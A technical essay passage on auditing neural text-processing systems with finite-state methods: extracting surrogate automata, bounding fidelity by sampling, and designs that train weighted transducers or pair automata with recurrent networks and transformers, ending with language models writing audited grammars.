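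The classifiers themselves were right 81% and 90% of the time. If a surrogate disagrees with the news classifier on 16% of titles, its accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 97%, depending on which of the two is right when they disagree. A surrogate that closely matches a poor network also copies its mistakes.

There is less evidence on transformers. Ginn and colleagues say that attempts to extract automata from them by Adriaensen and Maene (2024) and by Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) had mixed success. The query method of Weiss and colleagues can treat any language model, including a transformer, as a black box. But transformers work less like automata than recurrent networks do. They can also learn shortcuts that fail on longer inputs, and a surrogate built from short strings would miss those failures, as it did with the toy network.

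### From the surrogate to the network

To apply a proof about a surrogate to the network, an auditor needs two premises:

1. For every input in a stated set, the surrogate has property P.
2. For every input in that set, the surrogate and the network give the same output.

A proof that an extracted transducer has property P carries over to the network if the two give the same output for every input in the set the proof covers. An algorithm can often prove that the transducer has P, but proving that the network matches it requires an exact equivalence test. No such test exists for networks in general, and testing networks with finite precision is usually impractical. The extraction methods stop when they run out of time or when a search finds no more counterexamples, and neither proves equivalence.

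If the set is small enough to compare the two on every input, we can check property P directly on the network's outputs and don't need the surrogate. On larger sets, proving the second premise would show that the network has every property of the surrogate, which is usually much more than the auditor wanted to know. Proving this equivalence is likely to be harder than proving P, unless a theorem already provides it, as one does for linear second-order networks.

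Sampling supports a weaker conclusion. If the surrogate and the network agree on 3,000 fresh inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.1% of inputs from the same distribution. If the surrogate always satisfies property P, the network can violate P only where the two disagree, so the same bound applies to its violations.

We could get the same bound without a surrogate by checking property P on the network's own 3,000 outputs. The surrogate helps when there are many properties, because one comparison covers every property we can prove about the surrogate, including ones we think of later. If we test many properties separately, the chance that at least one bound is wrong grows with the number of properties.

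The bound gets weaker as fidelity falls. The toxic-comment surrogate disagrees with its network on 6% of comments, so even if we proved that the surrogate never breaks a rule, the network could still break it on about 6% of comments. That rate is far too high for a rule against errors such as misread prices.

The sample also has to come from the right distribution. Marzouk criticises extraction methods for giving a sentence like "I am happy" no more importance than "Be to tree", and proposes using a language model to represent how likely each string is in practice. The inputs must be new as well. Weiss and colleagues mention an experiment in which Kyle Gorman and Richard Sproat trained a network to imitate a transducer for number names. The network made no errors on 2.2 million development examples but made a few on another 240,000. Even one error per 240,000 would lead us to expect about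 nine in 2.2 million new examples. Perhaps the developers had used the first set to choose the network, so it was no longer a fair test.

### Finding mistakes and replacing the network

Extraction is more useful for finding mistakes, because a counterexample doesn't depend on the second premise. If an algorithm finds an input on which the surrogate breaks a rule, we can run the network on that input to check whether it breaks the rule too. In the currency example, the surrogate would yield "£ five euros", and running the network would show that this was a false alarm.

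Weiss and colleagues found mistakes in this way in an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network had correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search produced "25.net", which the network accepted as an email address although it has no "@". It also found "5x.nem" and "2hs.net". In 400 seconds, random sampling found only an example that the program had given it at the start. The extraction failed, since the best automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. The counterexamples were still genuine, because the program had checked each one on the network.

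An auditor can also avoid the second premise by replacing the network with the surrogate. A proof about the surrogate then applies to the system people use. The replacement may also have practical benefits. Okudono and colleagues' automata ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks they came from, even though only the networks used a graphics processor. Suresh and colleagues describe phone keyboards that use an automaton fitted to an LSTM, because the phone has little time and memory for each prediction.

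If an extracted transducer is meant to replace the network, its accuracy matters more than its fidelity to the network, and Ginn and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the task. They propose that an expert could correct an extracted transducer with small edits instead of writing one from scratch. Finding the errors by reading 280 states would be slow. But if somebody has also written a small transducer for the same task, and both are functional, an equivalence test can find an input on which they differ, and the expert can start with that input.

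## Can a learned component be built so that the guarantees hold by design?

Proofs about a transducer extracted from a neural network apply in full only if the transducer replaces the network. Engineers can avoid extraction by starting with a finite-state machine and training only parts of it. The parts they train determine how many of the exact checks are still possible.

### Training only the weights

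In the simplest design, an engineer writes the states and transitions, and training sets the weights. This works because a path sum consists of additions and multiplications, so it has a derivative with respect to every weight.

Suppose we want the toy normaliser to read "2 mA" as "two milliamperes". The paths with this output have a total weight of 0.78, and those through state 5 account for 0.63 of it, or 81%. Among all paths for "2 mA", those through state 5 account for only 70% of the weight. The difference, 0.11, is the derivative of the output's log-probability with respect to the log of the weight on the transition to state 5. For the transition to state 7, the shares are 19% and 30%, so the derivative is −0.11. Training therefore raises the first weight and lowers the second. A program can compute these derivatives from just two path sums, one over the paths with the correct output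 and one over all paths for the input.

Engineers had mostly used WFSTs to combine models after training. In *Differentiable Weighted Finite-State Transducers*, Hannun, Pratap and colleagues (2020) presented software that automatically calculates the derivatives needed to include WFSTs in training. In their handwriting tests, a neural network scored the letters in an image, and a finite-state machine added trainable weights for pairs of neighbouring letters. In one design, these weights cut the character error rate from 18.2% to 9.4%. In another, which allowed an optional "blank" symbol between letters, the rate was 6.4% with or without the weights. Including every possible pair can also make training slow. With 1,000 word fragments as the output units, one pass through the training data took almost five hours, compared with less than four minutes after pruning.

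Ondel Yang and colleagues have since made the calculation practical for much larger machines. General-purpose software stores every intermediate sum so it can work backwards through them. But in the log semiring, each term's share of a total depends only on the term and the total, so a program can discard the intermediate sums. This made the calculation orders of magnitude faster. They have used this method on graphs with millions of states and hundreds of millions of transitions, far larger than Yath's Khmer classifier. Their software doesn't yet run on graphics processors.

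If training changes only a transducer's weights, every check on the transducer still applies. Suppose the currency audit shows that no path leads from "£" to "euros". Training can't create such a path, so the result still holds. An auditor has to recalculate error probabilities after each change to the weights, but can use the same algorithms.

The disadvantage is that a weight can depend on the rest of the string only through the current state. For example, a weight that depends on the previous three letters may need a separate state for each of the 17,576 possible combinations.

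### Weights from a network that reads the input

*Weighting Finite-State Transductions With Neural Context* (Rastogi, Cotterell and Eisner, 2016) uses a neural network to supply the context. The task was to change one form of a verb into another, such as "say" into "said". The method composes the input with a small transducer whose state records only the last letter written. Each transition in the result applies at a particular position in the word; for example, one replaces the "y" of "say" with "i". LSTMs read the word in both directions, and the model computes each transition's weight from their summaries of the text on either side.

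For each input, this produces an ordinary weighted acceptor of possible outputs. A program can sum the weights of its paths exactly, so an auditor can calculate the probability of any regular set of outputs. A shortest-path algorithm finds the best path without beam search. Finding the most probable string remains NP-hard, but when Rastogi and colleagues summed over the 10,000 best paths instead of using only the best one, accuracy didn't improve significantly.

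Exact sums also avoid the distortion that masking causes in language models. *Constraining Linear-chain CRFs to Regular Languages* (2021) combines an automaton for the allowed outputs with a neural model that scores each output symbol and each pair of neighbouring symbols. A program can divide the weight of each allowed output by the total weight of all allowed outputs, which gives the model's exact distribution over them.

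Some checks across all inputs are lost, because the network can assign different weights for every input and no finite list of weights covers them all. There is no longer a general matrix formula for the total error rate over inputs of any length, or a general algorithm for comparing the probabilities of two such models. The set of possible outputs is still easy to check, because the network can make a path very improbable but can't add one that the transducer lacks.

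The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the transducer. The one in Rastogi and colleagues' experiments can delete any letter, replace it with any other, or insert up to three letters in a row. The output for an input of n letters therefore has at most 4n + 3 letters, so "say" can become any string of up to 15 letters. The model did much better than a standard WFST and than encoder-decoders with attention, but little can be proved about its possible outputs beyond their maximum length.

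### When a weight depends on the whole path

*Neural Finite State Transducers* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) uses a recurrent network to score each transition based on all the earlier ones on its path. The network can then give a higher score to a path that is consistent throughout, for example one that matches a speaker's accent.

A sentence might contain 30 measurements like "2 mA", each of which can be read as "two milliamperes" or "two milliamps". In an ordinary WFST, the weights for each measurement don't depend on the earlier choices, so a program can compute the total weight of all the readings from just 60 weights. If a network instead sets each weight according to the whole sequence of earlier choices, the first measurement has two weights, the second has four, because there are two possible beginnings, and the third has eight. That makes 14 weights for three measurements and more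 than two billion for 30. The program can't merge two beginnings that lead to the same state, because the network may assign different weights to the choices that follow them.

The network doesn't change which readings are possible. If the transducer has no path from "2 mA" to "two million liters", that pair has probability zero whatever the network's parameters are. Lin and colleagues call this a structural zero. An auditor can compute images and preimages from the transducer alone, before anyone trains the network.

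Exact sums are usually impractical, so Lin and colleagues estimate them by sampling 512 paths for each training example. *Structure-Aware Path Inference* (2023) designs and compares neural networks that help with inference in such models. In one version of Lin and colleagues' model, the probabilities of the transitions leaving each state always add up to 1, so the probability of any single path can be computed exactly. An auditor can then add up the probabilities of the most likely paths for an input-output pair to get a lower bound on the pair's probability, much as Wadhwa and colleagues do for a language model's responses.

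The table shows the percentage of test outputs that were exactly right. The first task converts English spelling to sound and sound to spelling, and its score is the average over both directions. The second turns a sequence of actions into an English command, and the test sequences are longer than the training sequences.

| Model | What the next step can depend on | Spelling and sound | Actions to commands |
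|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues' design | the input and the current state | 15.9 | 5.6 |
| Encoder-decoder with attention | the input and all earlier output | 28.9 | 9.0 |
| Lin and colleagues' design | the whole path so far | 31.8 | 15.6 |

In the first task, giving up exact sums doubled the accuracy. Adding expert knowledge, as extra transition labels for common spelling rules and classes of sound, raised accuracy from 29.3% to 31.8%. But the transducers in these experiments allowed every pair of strings, so they had no structural zeros, and the results don't show how much a restrictive grammar would lower accuracy.

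### A finite-state part inside a network

In these designs, every output has to follow a path through the transducer. Other designs use a finite-state machine inside a larger network, with ordinary layers between it and the output. For example, Hannun and colleagues replaced one layer of a handwriting recogniser with small trainable transducers that convert scores for letters into scores for word fragments. The new layer had 2,048 parameters instead of 79,000, and the error rate fell from 20.7% to 19.5%. Later layers can transform those scores in any way, so the transducers don't restrict the final text.

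Peng, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Recurrences*, showed that some existing recurrent networks already contain weighted automata. In the simplest case, each hidden unit holds a number c, which it updates by the rule

c ← f(x) × c + u(x),

where f and u depend only on the current symbol x. Suppose f is 0.5 for "a" and 0.8 for "b", while u is 0.5 for "a" and 0.2 for "b". If c starts at 0, it is 0.5 after "a" and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6 after "ab".

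A two-state acceptor gives the same result. It stays in its first state with weight 1 for each symbol, moves to the second on some symbol x with weight u(x), and then stays there with weight f(x) for each later symbol. On "ab", it can move on the "a", which gives a path weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, or on the "b", which gives 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The two weights sum to 0.6 again.

In an LSTM, by contrast, the values that play the role of f and u also depend on the previous hidden state, through nonlinear functions. Peng and colleagues suspect that LSTMs have no equivalent of this kind. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) notes that simple recurrent networks and GRUs do have one if we treat them as finite-state machines, but that it may need a very large number of states. Even some networks that meet the definition need too many states to be practical. In a quasi-recurrent network, for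 example, f and u depend on the last few words. With a vocabulary of 10,000, Peng and colleagues' construction needs roughly 20,000 states per hidden unit for a window of two words, and 200 million for three.

Peng and colleagues also designed a new network from a four-state acceptor that responds to single words and to pairs of words. With 10 million parameters, it had a perplexity of 66.3 on a standard set of news text. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between. An LSTM with 24 million parameters did worse, at 71.4. They point out that LSTMs can do much better with careful tuning, so the comparison shows only that the restriction need not reduce accuracy much.

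The exact equivalence test for weighted automata applies to a single hidden unit, if we treat its rounded weights as exact fractions. The result covers only one layer, because in a second layer f and u depend on the output of the first, and therefore on all the text so far. The networks in the experiments had two or three layers, followed by a softmax or a classifier, so the guarantee doesn't cover their predictions. *Interpretable Predictive Models for Healthcare via Rational Logistic Regression* (2024) builds on similar automata to make health predictions. Its inputs are lists of real numbers, so an auditor has no finite alphabet to work with.

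### An automaton beside a transformer

In *Rational Transductors*, Mohri connects a weighted automaton to every layer of a transformer. The automaton's state is a short list of numbers h, and each input symbol x has its own matrix M(x), which updates the state by the rule

h ← M(x) h.

For parity, the state needs only two numbers. It starts as (1, 0), which means "even". The matrix for the symbol 0 leaves the state unchanged, and the matrix for 1 swaps the two numbers. After "1011", the state is (0, 1), which means "odd". Each layer of the transformer receives its own learned projection of the state as an extra input. The updates are matrix multiplications, so a program can combine them in pairs, like the swaps in the shell game, instead of applying them one at a time.

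One test was to count the 1s in a string modulo 5. After training on strings of 40 symbols, the combined model was still more than 99% accurate at 1,000 symbols, while an ordinary transformer did no better than chance. Another test was to add numbers longer than the 10 to 40 digits used in training. The combined model made no errors at up to 1,000 digits, while the transformer got every 100-digit sum wrong. The transformer was a weak baseline because its learned position codes remain random beyond the training length. Mohri also chose a suitable type of matrix for each task and didn't test the design on natural language.

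The theorems show that suitable matrices exist, but training may only approximate them. Mohri proves that errors can't build up without limit if each matrix shrinks the state by at least 1%. For example, if each step adds an error of at most 0.001 and the state has length at most 1, the total error stays below 0.1. But the bound doesn't apply to counting, which requires matrices that don't shrink the state.

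Mohri therefore uses matrices that preserve the length of the state exactly, but this doesn't guarantee the correct angle of rotation. To count modulo 5, a matrix could rotate the state by 72° for each 1. If the trained matrix rotated it by 72.01° instead, the state would be 5° off after 500 ones, which probably wouldn't show up in a test on 1,000 symbols. After 3,600 ones, it would be 36° off, halfway to the next count.

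An auditor can look for such faults by comparing the automaton with a hand-written one. But even if the automaton is correct, the transformer may not use its state, or may use it incorrectly, and a softmax output gives every string some probability. Engineers would still need a mask or a transducer at the end to rule out a forbidden output.

The automaton also has to be small. Mohri recommends state vectors of 4 to 32 numbers, because the time needed to combine two matrices grows with the cube of the vector's length. If the vector had one number for each state of Yath's Khmer classifier, combining a single pair of matrices would take about 8 × 10¹⁶ multiplications.

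### Letting a language model write the grammar

A language model can also write the rules for a transducer, which then transforms text without the model. All the exact checks apply to the component people use, however the model arrived at the rules. The transducer also takes no more compute to run than one written by a person.

Claude Opus 4.8 could write accurate programs for Li and Sproat's invented number systems, but no algorithm can decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether it ever produces a forbidden output. An auditor could run the program on every number below a million. If inputs can be any length, it is safer to have the model write in a restricted language that compiles into transducers, such as ordered rewrite rules or BEK.

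If the model makes a mistake like the one in the currency audit, it can also use the counterexample to revise the rules, and the program repeats the audit after each revision. If an audit finds no counterexamples, the property holds for every input, even if the model can't explain why its correction works.

Somebody still has to choose the properties to check. If the same model writes both the grammar and the specification, it may make the same mistake in both, and the audit will still pass. Testing equivalence against a separately written grammar offers some protection, but two models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so a person who knows the language should at least review the specification.

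A system built this way loses the language model's ability to use context that the grammar doesn't cover, unless it keeps the model to choose among the grammar's readings, as Bakhturina and colleagues' system does.
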